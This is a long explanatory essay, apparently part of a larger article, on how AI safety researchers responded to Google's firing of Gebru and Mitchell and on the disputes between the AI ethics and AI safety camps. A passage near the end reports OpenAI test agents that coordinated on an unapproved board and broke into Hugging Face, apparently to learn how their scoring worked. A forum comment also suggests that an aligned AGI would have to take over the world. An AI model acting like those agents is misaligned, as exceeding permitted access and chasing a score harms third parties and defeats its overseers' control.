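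Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, protested inside the company. He worked on the security of machine learning, a subject close to technical safety research, and was the lead author of the study on extracting personal details that Bender and colleagues had cited. In a long internal email, he complained that lawyers had altered another paper on language models after Gebru's exit, and compared them to "Big Brother stepping in". The changes, he wrote, played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's own technology.

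### Jack Clark

Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director until late 2020 and then helped found Anthropic, which several of OpenAI's safety researchers set up in 2021. He was among the people who gave Gebru feedback on the paper, according to *Google AI's ethics crisis*, published in the machine-learning newsletter Dynamically Typed in December 2020. This rests on a single report, but it fits Gebru's account of how she chose readers, because she wanted developers' views and Clark had co-written the GPT-3 paper.

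Clark also criticised Google publicly. When Pichai apologised in a staff memo for the doubts Gebru's departure had caused but did not address the main complaint, Dynamically Typed's *Google AI ethics crisis updates* pointed readers to Clark's and Gebru's reactions. Clark (2020) went further later that month in his newsletter, *Import AI 229*, writing plainly that Google had fired Gebru and accusing it of censoring its scientists. He called its attitude "absurd, patronizing, and ultimately corrosive to civilisation-level scientific progress", and compared it to that of medieval priests who kept knowledge inside monasteries.

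Clark was responding to a Reuters investigation, which had found that Google's publicity, policy and legal staff had been softening research papers for months. The draft of one paper, on systems that recommend videos and other content, raised concerns that these systems could spread disinformation and produce unfair results. In the published version, the same systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and Google's researchers were no longer credited.

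Its subtitle was "Aligning Recommender Systems with Human Values", and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an established alignment researcher, was among the authors still named on it. Safety researchers therefore had a direct reason to care about Google's editing, since Google had edited work on their own subject.

Clark's complaint is good evidence that not everyone close to AI safety stayed silent, but weaker evidence about safety researchers as a group, since he was a former journalist who worked on policy. He objected to a company suppressing research. In the same issue he praised MIRI for admitting that some of its secret projects had failed, which also reflected his wish for research institutions to be more open. He did not use the affair to argue that developers should stop making models larger, and Anthropic went on to train large models of its own.

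### The LessWrong post

On the day Google fired Mitchell, another Google employee wrote an essay about the two dismissals and cross-posted it to LessWrong as *Google’s Ethical AI team and AI Safety* (2021). The employee had been thinking about the issue since Gebru's exit and complained that nobody else had written about it.

The post's author did not admire the paper and considered energy use a low priority, because it could be weighed against AI's benefits and future technology could remove the carbon. The author also thought Gebru and Mitchell's work was about as valuable as most of the day-to-day work of Google's staff. The author was worried about a plan that relied on teams like theirs to prevent catastrophe.

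The plan concerned artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a system about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. The author expected an aligned AGI to take two weeks to five years longer to build than an unaligned one. Large organisations would probably have time for some delay. AI improves with compute, and they can buy more of it, so they could build AGI between one and a half and ten years before small groups could. Once small groups could build AGI, one of them would eventually build a misaligned one by accident. The author put the chance of this at 10 percent within two years, 50 percent within ten and about 80 percent within thirty.

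A large company would therefore have limited time to act once researchers had solved alignment. Suppose the company has a head start of one and a half years, a small group makes its fatal mistake two years after that head start ends, and alignment adds five years to the work. The company would finish a year and a half too late, even if every manager agreed at once.

The author expected managers to resist aligning a system, because doing so would probably make it slower to build or worse at something they cared about. An ethics team could help, because some of its members would follow alignment research and recognise a solution when it appeared. They would also have experience of changing real projects, and enough standing to stop a manager who wanted to release the product immediately. The author estimated that such a team could get a solution adopted six months to ten years sooner than any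 other team. The author also put the chance that an ethics team would impose a solution, if it had one and was in a position to do so, at 80 percent or more, against about 30 percent for any other team.

The author saw the firings as "a direct refutation" of the step in this plan where the ethics team persuades other teams to act. Gebru and Mitchell had pushed for wider action, and Google had retaliated. They had also raised racial equity and climate change, causes the author expected a large majority of Google's staff to support. If an ethics team could not win on those subjects, it had little hope with a demand that was stranger and more expensive. The author had also assumed that companies would keep ethics teams to protect their reputations, yet Google had carried on through nearly three months of bad press.

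The author described feeling despair but was not certain of disaster. The author thought that alignment might be easy, that new ethics teams might form elsewhere, perhaps in the American government, or that the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI might have quiet ways of getting a solution adopted. Employees could also, in the author's view, put pressure on companies through groups such as the new Alphabet Workers Union, which Mitchell had joined.

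The Ethical AI team had persuaded other teams before, so "refutation" was too strong a word. Simonite describes how the team got Gmail to stop suggesting replies that assumed an engineer was a man. It also persuaded Google's cloud division to publish summaries of what its models could and could not do, and helped limit a face-recognition service to public figures and media customers. The team could win changes to particular products, but it lost when its work touched a technology that the whole company was counting on. The author's plan would have required the team to win a dispute over that kind of technology.

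The plan also assumed, less plausibly, that people on ethics teams would follow alignment research. In 2016 Gebru had written that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world". One commenter asked how much overlap and cultural compatibility there was between researchers like her and those like Paul Christiano. The commenter thought there ought to be plenty, since the skills needed to keep a credit-scoring system from being racist should be a subset of those needed to keep an AGI from destroying everything of value.

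### How LessWrong's readers replied

Some readers downvoted *Google's Ethical AI team and AI Safety*. One commenter, who had found the post helpful, could not understand why. Another replied that the firings had nothing to do with alignment and were part of "a current battle in the culture war". The author was grateful for this explanation, which clarified why almost nobody was discussing the plan.

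A Microsoft employee who did not work on AI raised a more substantial objection. Microsoft's leaders worried that AI would be biased or make mistakes, the commenter wrote, whereas people on LessWrong worried that it would be too good at pursuing the wrong objective. These seemed "mostly opposite concerns", so an ethics team might have no interest in promoting an alignment solution. The author disagreed. A system may make harmful mistakes because its designers specified the wrong goal, or because training gave it a different goal from the one they specified. Alignment researchers study both problems. The author thought the failure to see this connection was perhaps the biggest single problem in both fields, and was puzzled that no one else seemed to think so.

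Another commenter thought the plan would have failed whatever Google did to Gebru. An aligned AGI would have to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, which would amount to taking over the world. A team that understood this would work in secret and avoid an ethics panel. Any open attempt to choose the system's values would also set off a huge political fight. Someone who held this view could take alignment very seriously and still think that the fate of a corporate ethics team mattered little.

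Other readers wanted to avoid the subject. One questioned why the author thought Google was in the wrong, and advised against much further discussion on LessWrong because it might antagonise "various camps interested in AI". The author replied that people should need a strong reason not to discuss something so relevant to the site's purpose. Another reader had already learned what mattered for AI governance from the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and saw the rest as a mixture of corporate politics, reputation management and culture war. This reader called it "too messy" and wrote that following it would take time from other things.

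After reading a Reddit thread on the firings, the author concluded that people were afraid to say anything others might see as political, "so are saying nothing". The author planned to restate the argument with fewer references to Gebru and Mitchell. A commenter warned that this would lose useful facts about how such teams work. Another suggested asking people to comment privately. Some of them may have had opinions they did not want to post.

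### The EA Forum post

The author of a post on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, went much further. *Google's ethics is alarming* introduced a YouTube video made after Mitchell's dismissal. Its author, who also worked on Tournesol, a project to improve the ethics of recommendation algorithms, described Google as developing the most sophisticated AI systems ever built while going after the employees who raised concerns about them. The author called this a worst-case scenario for the governance of AI safety, and wrote that there was nowhere near enough social or legal pressure "to slow down the race" and that even effective altruists were neglecting the problem.

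The author treated the firings, the harms of existing algorithms and the race to build larger models as a single problem, and wanted people to slow the race. This is almost exactly the argument that few safety researchers are thought to have made.

The commenters mostly discussed whether the video was fair. One wrote that it presented the dismissals only as punishment for criticism. The video should have mentioned Google's complaint about missing research, Gebru's advice to colleagues to stop their diversity work and the allegation that Mitchell had shared company correspondence. Another commenter called the video sensationalist and wrote that the only evidence that Google had fired Gebru seemed to be her own claim. That was wrong, because Kacholia's email had ended her employment earlier than she proposed. But the commenter was right that viewers should have heard Google's side.

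A third commenter wrote that researchers at Google should feel free to expose ethical problems, but that the founders of the Ethical AI team had perhaps been the wrong people for the job. One of them had sworn at somebody who asked about the ethics of political violence, whereas Croak wanted a more diplomatic conversation. Another commenter added that the question had been whether she supported "mob violence, as long as it comes from the left". None of these commenters discussed the proposal to slow the race.

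### What the forum posts can show

Two posts and about twenty comments are a small sample of a community with hundreds of researchers. Forum commenters are self-selected, and many use pseudonyms, so readers often cannot tell a professional safety researcher from an interested programmer. The Microsoft employee, for example, did not work on AI at all. Downvotes also come without reasons. A voter may think a post is badly argued, off topic or likely to start a fight, and the explanation about the culture war was one person's guess at what other voters were thinking.

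The posts show that at least two people who cared about AI catastrophe saw the firings as a serious warning and wrote about it where safety researchers would see it. They also show that some readers deliberately kept away, but not how common this was.

Silence is even harder to interpret. A researcher who wrote nothing in February 2021 may have disliked the ethics critics, feared a public row, worked for a company that discouraged comment, supported Gebru in private or been busy with something else. People in any field rarely write about personnel disputes at other organisations. A fair test would compare safety researchers with another group that had as much reason to care, such as specialists in machine-learning security, but nobody seems to have done this.

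### The laboratories' own papers on risk

Meanwhile, the companies and their partners were writing about many of the same harms. On 14 October 2020, a week after the FAccT deadline, OpenAI and Stanford held a workshop on GPT-3, which Alex Tamkin, Miles Brundage, Clark and Deep Ganguli summarised the following February. The participants discussed bias and disinformation at length. Some thought a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results, and they widely agreed that leading developers should use that time to set responsible norms. On this view, other companies would soon build such models anyway, and the main question was how to build them well.

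Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* in December 2021. They listed 21 risks, including discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use and environmental damage. "Stochastic Parrots", which they cited, had already covered much of this. Geoffrey Irving, a leading safety researcher, and Abeba Birhane, a critic of large datasets whose work Bender and colleagues had quoted, were both co-authors, so people from the two camps could evidently write a paper together. But Weidinger and her colleagues concentrated on understanding and reducing the risks, and did not ask DeepMind or anyone else to stop making models larger. The same month, DeepMind announced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, in a paper that Weidinger and Irving also co-wrote.

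*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, came closer to an argument for caution. They argued that developers could predict how far a larger model's loss would fall, but not which particular abilities or harms would appear. In one experiment they had a language model predict reoffending, the ethics field's standard example, and found racial bias similar to that of the software American courts used. They presented the work at FAccT. They recommended better testing, including deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and more computing power for universities so that outsiders could study large models, but they did not call for restraint.

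Bender and colleagues had asked whether researchers or the public needed larger language models at all. The laboratories' papers mostly did not address this question, but some of their authors may have had doubts that they left out. Employers can review what their researchers publish, as the dispute at Google had shown, and DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company.

In a talk in September 2022, Bender considered what had changed since the paper came out. She asked whether documentation of data and models had become more common and whether people were more aware of the risks, and answered both questions "Yes, but…". She answered "No" when she asked whether the development of large language models had slowed down. Her slides listed five models that had appeared since the paper, including Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3.

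## The view that the two groups disagreed about the technology and its harms

Safety researchers may not have joined the ethics critics because they thought the critics were wrong. In the strongest version of this explanation, the two groups expected different things from larger language models and ranked AI's harms differently, so each believed the other was working on the wrong problem. This explanation could hold even if no one was timid or prejudiced.

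### Mimicry or competence

The main statement of the disagreement from the time is *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (2022), by the journalist Kelsey Piper. She described AI ethics as concerned especially with privacy and bias, as when a system refuses women a credit limit that it would grant to equally qualified men. She wrote that alignment researchers feared that methods of training and overseeing AI would work less and less well as systems grew more powerful, and that humanity would end up handing its future to systems whose goals it did not understand and could no longer influence. Piper shared this fear, and she wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism.

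In her Vox article, Piper nevertheless agreed with the ethics critics about the systems of 2022. She called them "stupid", in a sense, and thought they did harm mostly by repeating the harms in their training data or when people misused them. They lacked a good model of the world and nobody had connected them to "the levers of power", which kept them from being more dangerous. Piper expected both limits to disappear, because some teams were training models to understand the world better and others were trying to build AI-powered drones, bombs and factories.

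The ethics critics doubted that scaling would give a language model any grasp of the world. Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". In *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line reading of that passage, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) takes this to mean that a language model reflects how people talk about the world, including their biases and gaps, and not the world itself. If that is right, a larger model will imitate people more convincingly but may come no closer to making and carrying out a plan.

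Suppose a chatbot gives a patient bad medical advice. An ethics critic would ask why a company sold a text generator as a source of medical advice and who will be held responsible for the injury. A safety researcher would ask whether the model could have given the right advice and, if so, why training had not made it do so. The safety researcher's question matters more as models improve, but it makes little sense to someone who expects them only to get better at mimicry.

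Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were themselves divided. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed NLP researchers in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. The respondents split almost exactly in half on whether language models understand language, and again on the importance of artificial general intelligence. When asked to guess their colleagues' answers, they greatly overestimated how many believed that scaling could solve real-world problems, so critics of scaling could easily have felt more outnumbered than they were.

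The two groups were partly arguing about different systems. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* criticizes public debate for confusing large models that seem intelligent with statistical systems that make decisions about people. The software that courts used to predict reoffending contained no language model, and nobody expected it to escape human control. A safety researcher could accept all the ethics field's findings about that software and still fear GPT-3's successors.

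### Which harms come first

Suppose a foundation can afford one of two programmes. The first is an audit of software that hospitals use to decide which patients need extra care, and it is certain to prevent 100 deaths among patients whom the software overlooks. The alternative is research to prevent an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone. The expected number of lives that the research saves is

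p × r × N

where p is the chance of the catastrophe without the research, r is the share of that chance that the research removes, and N is the number of lives at stake. All the figures below are invented.

| Assumptions | Counting the 8 billion people now alive | Counting a trillion people, present and future |
|---|---|---|
| A worried funder: p is 5 percent, r is one in 100,000 | 4,000 lives | 500,000 lives |
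| A sceptical funder: p is 0.1 percent, r is one in a million | 8 lives | 1,000 lives |
| The hospital audit | 100 lives | 100 lives |

The worried funder should choose the research even if only living people count, because it saves 40 times as many lives in expectation as the audit. The sceptic should choose the audit if only living people count. But a sceptic who also counts future people, as longtermists do, should choose the research, because it then saves ten times as many lives in expectation.

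Much of the dispute over priorities therefore follows from the dispute over the technology. Someone who thinks language models are mimics will set p near zero, at least for catastrophes that such models might cause, and can choose the audit without disagreeing morally with the worried funder.

Critics also object to the method. If only living people count, the research saves more lives in expectation than the audit whenever p × r is more than one in 80 million, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish one in 80 million from one in 800 million. The research might also backfire, for instance by helping a company build a dangerous system sooner. The worried funder's estimate of 4,000 lives saved would fall to 800 if the research had a 60 percent chance of helping and a 40 percent chance of doing equal damage, and to zero if the chances were even.

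In a lecture in November 2024, Bender asked whether any other area of science or technology judged "what's happening now based on an imagined future", as The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports. She was talking about people who excuse AI's present faults by promising later benefits, but the complaint applies equally to predictions of catastrophe. Other fields often do this. Engineers, for example, design stores for nuclear waste to last for thousands of years. But they can measure rock and radioactive decay, and safety researchers in 2021 had no comparable measurements for p or r. A safety researcher could answer that paying only for the audit also relies on a guess, that p × r is below one in 80 million.

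The formula also ignores who is harmed. If the overlooked patients are mostly Black, a funder could give their lives extra weight, but the worried funder would have to count each of them 40 times to change the result. Many ethics critics would also reject the weighting. The company selling the software is wronging those patients now, and their claim against it is no weaker because another risk might harm more people. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore*, written by a white man in Europe, admits that he leaned by default towards global problems because AI systems discriminated least against people like him. For some people, he wrote, the supposedly lesser problems were as existential as the ones that safety researchers warned about.

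Bender makes the harshest version of the charge in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Discussing work by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, she describes a group of ideologies, including longtermism, in which present-day suffering is "counted as immaterial" against a far future with enormous numbers of simulated people. The right-hand column of the table shows how this can happen. The 100 deaths still count there, but they can no longer affect the decision. The charge does not fit the worried funder in the middle column, who cares only about people alive now and thinks the danger to them is greater.

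### Why disagreement did not rule out a common cause

People who disagree about why scaling is dangerous can still agree to slow it. In 2021 companies were using more data and computing power to make models both more fluent and more capable, so a limit on either resource would have restrained the mimicry Bender feared as well as the competence Piper feared.

The disagreement about the technology and its harms was a good reason for safety researchers not to spend their careers documenting datasets, and for ethics researchers not to study how to control a superhuman machine. It was a much weaker reason for safety researchers not to sign a letter or write a supportive post, either of which might take an hour.

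Piper's own article shows how much the groups had in common. She wrote that ethicists and alignment researchers were often working on similar problems, and that society was giving decisions to systems it could not always audit and that lawmakers did not know nearly enough about to regulate. A paper at FAccT could have made the same point about these systems. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on the EA Forum, goes further, treating all the main harms as results of concentrating power in and through AI.

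Disagreement also doesn't explain the hostility, since different forecasts alone do not usually make people despise each other. Häggström (2024) recalls a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI. Only months earlier, Aaronson had thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström considered this exaggerated but truer than one might wish. NLP researchers were just as evenly divided about understanding and general intelligence, yet they still belonged to one field.

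### What larger models turned out to do

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as Aaronson's talk. Many experts besides the ethics critics had misjudged what was coming. The rapid growth of language models took many people in NLP by surprise, according to Quanta Magazine (2025), whose own 2019 report on BERT did not use the phrase "large language model".

Some ethics researchers changed their minds early. Kristian Lum, a researcher involved in running FAccT, warned that the field would lose its credibility if it kept "pushing the snake oil narrative", as The Algorithmic Bridge quotes her. She agreed that the models made stupid mistakes and invented things, but said anyone with a ChatGPT account could see that they were "incredibly powerful". She thought this made research on their harms more urgent. Lum had moved towards the safety researchers' view of the technology but kept the ethics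 field's priorities, so it was possible to agree about the technology without agreeing about what to prioritise.

The models have improved a great deal since then. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. When it launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that the problems had become too easy to distinguish between strong models' abilities. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many came with proofs that a computer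 can check, and that OpenAI acknowledged the others could contain errors.

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. It times how long skilled people take on each task, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives this length as 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026 METR estimated the length for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the limit of what its tasks can measure reliably.

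Agents remain much weaker at some open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both sets of results.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

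Safety researchers had long warned that a system might pursue a score by means its designers never authorised. This was a real case, and it harmed another company, though it was far from a catastrophe. OpenAI had chosen to build agents that could hack and to set them hacking, so an ethics critic could reasonably describe the event as corporate negligence. But someone who expected larger models only to become better mimics would not have predicted it.

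### Why the argument about meaning continues

These results refute any prediction that language models would be of little practical use. They do not settle whether the models understand anything in Bender and Koller's sense, because test scores do not measure whether words are linked to what a speaker intends. Mathematics is an especially poor test of this. A simple program can check a formal proof just by comparing symbols, so a correct proof cannot show that its source attached meaning to them.

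In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) gives an example of what else she thinks meaning involves. Ann wonders whether to take her umbrella and asks Bob if it is raining. Bob says yes. When Ann concludes that he thinks she should take the umbrella, he protests that he never said that. They agree about the weather and the dictionary meaning of "yes", but disagree about what Bob meant by his answer.

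Salvaggio applies the same idea to newer chatbots. A model with access to live timetables can tell a passenger whether a train has left. This makes it more useful, but in his view it changes little about meaning, because the model receives that information as text too. He finds it harder to accept the claim that a model's text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, since an entire industry now adjusts that text to suit an imagined reader. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and often on images and on whether the programs the models write run. Bender and Koller's argument is about models trained only on text, so it does not straightforwardly cover these.

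Whether language models understand what they write matters less for safety than the length of the argument suggests. Piper's fear depended on what systems could do. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without meaning anything by its moves, and the intrusion at Hugging Face was the same whether or not the agents understood their messages.

Bender has not changed her position. In her encyclopedia article she writes that chatbots "at a fundamental level" still only manipulate linguistic form. When developers claim that a model has a capability such as reasoning, they are extrapolating from a limited set of test questions. She considers such claims unsupported without a theory of how the system gets its answers, since the testers may be mistaking patterns in words for reasoning. Her concern about the tests is reasonable. In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on a popular coding test, SWE-bench Verified,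 partly because leading models had been trained on some of its problems. Her objection is much less persuasive when a model produces a machine-checked proof of a new result or breaks into a computer system.

Her strongest statements about reliability have held up poorly. In the 2024 lecture she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the models to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. A model that scores 97.6 percent on FrontierMath is not answering at random. She may have meant that a model does not aim at the truth, so its correct answers are a by-product of predicting words. That claim is compatible with any score, but users can't tell from it how often the answers will be wrong, which is what the comparison was meant to convey.

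TIME quotes Bender as saying that to expect a system to learn things that are not in its training data is "expecting magic". Whether the mathematical results contradict her depends on how strictly one reads the remark, because a new proof is not in the data, although the methods it combines may be. She does not accept performance as evidence of intelligence at all. In *"Yapay zeka" hakkında konuşmamız gerekiyor*, a Turkish translation of an article for Tech Policy Press, she and Inie argue that even flawless performance of a task people associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent.

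In November 2026 Bender told the Spanish newspaper El Español that people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to solve every problem are telling the same story, in which an all-powerful machine is inevitable and imminent. She called this a fantasy that helps companies sell their products. In the interview, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she also called on governments to regulate companies rather than "thinking machines", with laws on privacy, fraud, disinformation, cybercrime and the environmental effects of data centres. A law of that kind could have applied to the Hugging Face attack regardless of what the agents understood. Gebru has also remained a critic. In a podcast introduced by Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, she describes the environmental damage from AI data centres and argues that they are not really necessary.

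Other critics have adjusted the "stochastic parrot" metaphor. Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* proposes "stochastic flocks" instead for agentic systems, in which software carries out a task over many steps.

### The harms the critics foresaw

Bender and colleagues warned that readers would imagine a mind behind fluent text. Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026) cites a study in which more than a quarter of American adults, and nearly 40 percent of those under 50, used chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. People can enjoy a chatbot's company without believing it has a mind, and doing so is not always harmful. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that people felt less lonely, at least for a while, after talking to a chatbot built to be caring. The psychologist Anat Perry worried that chatbots always take the user's side, whereas a friend will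 sometimes tell you to apologise.

The warning about fluent text that nobody vouches for also proved correct. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up.

Later research also supported the warning about stereotypes. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. Training on human ratings had made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable without removing this prejudice. A test that only asked models to describe Black people would have missed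 it, much as Bender and colleagues had feared when they argued that testing a finished model was not enough.

Ethics researchers had long complained that AI companies hide and underpay the people whose work they depend on. Bender's encyclopedia article describes translators who lost work when ChatGPT became popular and then received offers to correct machine translations for less money, though the job was not correspondingly easier. It also mentions Mercor, a firm that supplies AI companies with gig workers, including doctors and lawyers, to label data. By late 2025 investors valued Mercor at $10 billion.

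At least one danger the critics listed has grown because the models became more capable than the critics expected. In 2021 they worried that extremists would use GPT-3 to fill a message board with imaginary supporters. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems could out-argue champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money.

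## The view that opposing larger models was too costly for safety researchers

Some safety researchers may have thought that the critics had a point and kept quiet anyway. AI companies employed many of them, paid for their research and owned the models they wanted to study. Siding with two people whom Google had just forced out could put their jobs, funding and access to models at risk.

### Friends in the laboratories

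Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog was popular in the safety community, set out this reasoning in August 2022 in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an Astral Codex Ten essay usually cited as *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*. He imagined a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to the same "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties, and he wrote that AI safety already worked like that. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which he also considered the two biggest AI developers. People worried about AI had helped found both companies and Anthropic.

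Readers often asked Alexander why the movement did not fight the companies, as environmentalists fight oil firms. He answered that the companies had been "very nice to us". They paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and they might stop if safety researchers turned against them. The field also needed recruits, mostly students and academics who liked AI research and so far had nothing against safety. If there were a fight, they might come to see safety researchers as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The companies might also cooperate on partial measures. One team was trying to get them to agree on a policy for publishing dangerous results, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sometimes said he might slow down as his company approached superintelligence.

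Alexander also argued that a campaign to shame developers would mostly hurt those capable of shame, which he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that companies such as Facebook and Salesforce would then take the lead. He asked whether readers would rather have superintelligence built by OpenAI in 2040, by Facebook in 2044 or by China in 2048. He had made up the dates, and he admitted that a thirty-year gap might change the answer, because researchers could learn a great deal about alignment in that time. Still, he called the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

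Alexander was not a safety researcher, and he wrote his essay 20 months after Gebru left Google, so it is only indirect evidence of what safety researchers thought at the time. But his premise about competition was older than the essay, since some participants in the 2020 workshop on GPT-3 already expected rivals to catch up quickly.

### Access to the largest models

Some researchers believed they could not do their jobs without large models. In the Vox article *The case for slowing down AI*, Sigal Samuel described people who feared advanced AI and were building it themselves. They reasoned that they had to work with more sophisticated systems to learn how such systems fail.

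Anthropic's founders built a company around a similar idea after leaving OpenAI. When Anthropic announced $580 million of investment, its president said it wanted to "responsibly explore and develop safe AI systems as we scale", in a statement that Alexander quotes. The company therefore planned to scale its models. Anthropic's 2022 paper on the unpredictability of large models also gave a scientific reason to do so. If some harms appear only in large models, researchers cannot study them in small ones.

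The strength of this argument depends on the kind of research. Matuschak, in *Slow down AI*, thinks it probably holds for training a model on people's ratings of its answers. But he notes that much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts inside a network do, came from studying very small systems. The argument also supports having large models more than it supports making even larger ones. Researchers understood GPT-3 poorly in 2021, so they would have had plenty to study if models had stopped growing at that size.

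A more careful version of this view is about timing. If safety research is most useful shortly before dangerous systems arrive, and the field can win only a limited amount of delay, safety researchers should save that delay for later. Joining the critics in 2021 would then have wasted some of it. But the amount of delay may not be fixed. An early campaign might have made a later one easier by getting companies used to outside limits and giving the two groups practice at working together.

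### What the costs meant in Google's case

These reasons applied more strongly to opposing large models than to defending Gebru and Mitchell. Alexander worried that criticism would slow the careful developers, and he did not count Google's research division among them. A campaign that slowed only that division might have helped OpenAI, which would have been good by his reasoning. When Jack Clark accused Google of censorship, for example, he was criticising a competitor of his former employer.

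Endorsing "Stochastic Parrots" would have been harder. Bender and colleagues objected to the whole trend towards larger models, including OpenAI's, and Anthropic's founders could hardly have agreed that the field should back away from them while raising money to build more. Safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister company, were in the most awkward position.

The firings made speaking up look more dangerous, since they showed that Google would fire prominent internal critics. But they also made the companies' goodwill look less valuable. Safety researchers kept quiet partly so that managers would listen to them when it mattered, and the Google employee who posted on LessWrong had concluded from the firings that managers might not listen.

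### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2022) answered Alexander at length that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She reported that people worried about extinction had habitually "dismissed and ignored" proposals to slow AI down, although many accepted that they should not speed it up. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, noted that she was describing her own part of a large community. She thought her colleagues were applying a double standard, because they had spent years trying to design a safe superhuman machine yet considered it hopelessly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one.

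Grace pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different politics have also mostly avoided cloning people, without any treaty. Grace used the vaccine example only to show that restraint is possible, though it also shows that restraint can do terrible harm.

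Grace also disputed the argument about competition, using a simple game. Two developers each decide whether to build a powerful AI system. Building costs one unit. If only one of them builds and everyone survives, the builder takes ten units from the other. If either builds, there is a chance, d, of a catastrophe in which both lose ten units. With d at 50 percent, the first developer can expect these results:

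| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The first developer builds | −6 | −1 |
| The first developer holds back | −10 | 0 |

When the risk of catastrophe, d, is between 45 and 90 percent, each developer does best by copying the other. If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20d, so it is the better choice only when d is below 45 percent. If the rival builds, building is the better choice until d reaches 90 percent.

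Ten units is a very small loss to assign to everyone's death, and Grace acknowledged that her numbers were made up. If each side lost 100 units in a catastrophe, a developer whose rival held back should do the same once the risk passed about 8 percent. Grace reports that the typical machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. The game therefore does not show that developers have to race. But a developer has this reason to hold back only if its rival would too, and a rival who thinks the danger is imaginary will build whatever others do. Alexander had such a rival in mind when he mentioned Mark Zuckerberg, who had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible".

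Grace was more persuasive about loyalty. Some safety researchers felt that campaigning for slower progress would be "defecting" against friends who built AI. She replied that most of those friends did not want to destroy the world either, and that nobody has a moral right to endanger it. If safety researchers feared retaliation, she thought they should say so rather than describe caution as a betrayal. Their dependence on the companies gave those companies power over them, but it did not create a duty to stay quiet.

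She also asked who "we" meant when people said that "we" could not risk opposing the companies. Even if safety researchers had to protect their friendships, many people outside their community had a stake in AI and no such friendships to lose. She asked whether some of them could do the work instead.

The ethics critics were obvious potential allies for safety researchers who wanted to slow AI. They already opposed larger models, and two of them had lost their jobs at Google. One of the three kinds of slowdown Grace listed would happen if there was "broadscale concern about very large AI models" and people and money moved to other projects. Bender and colleagues had recommended something similar. Grace also argued that the public and regulators could slow AI without understanding the danger exactly, so by her reasoning it should not have mattered that the critics worried about bias rather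 than extinction.

Grace never discusses the AI ethics critics as partners. She mentions algorithmic bias once, to say that the strangers she talks to about AI usually worry more about it killing everyone. Alexander, who thought a fight with the companies unwise, did include "algorithmic fairness proponents" in a possible coalition with trade unions, anti-tech conservatives and opponents of surveillance, but he expected it to form only once AI had made the world much stranger.

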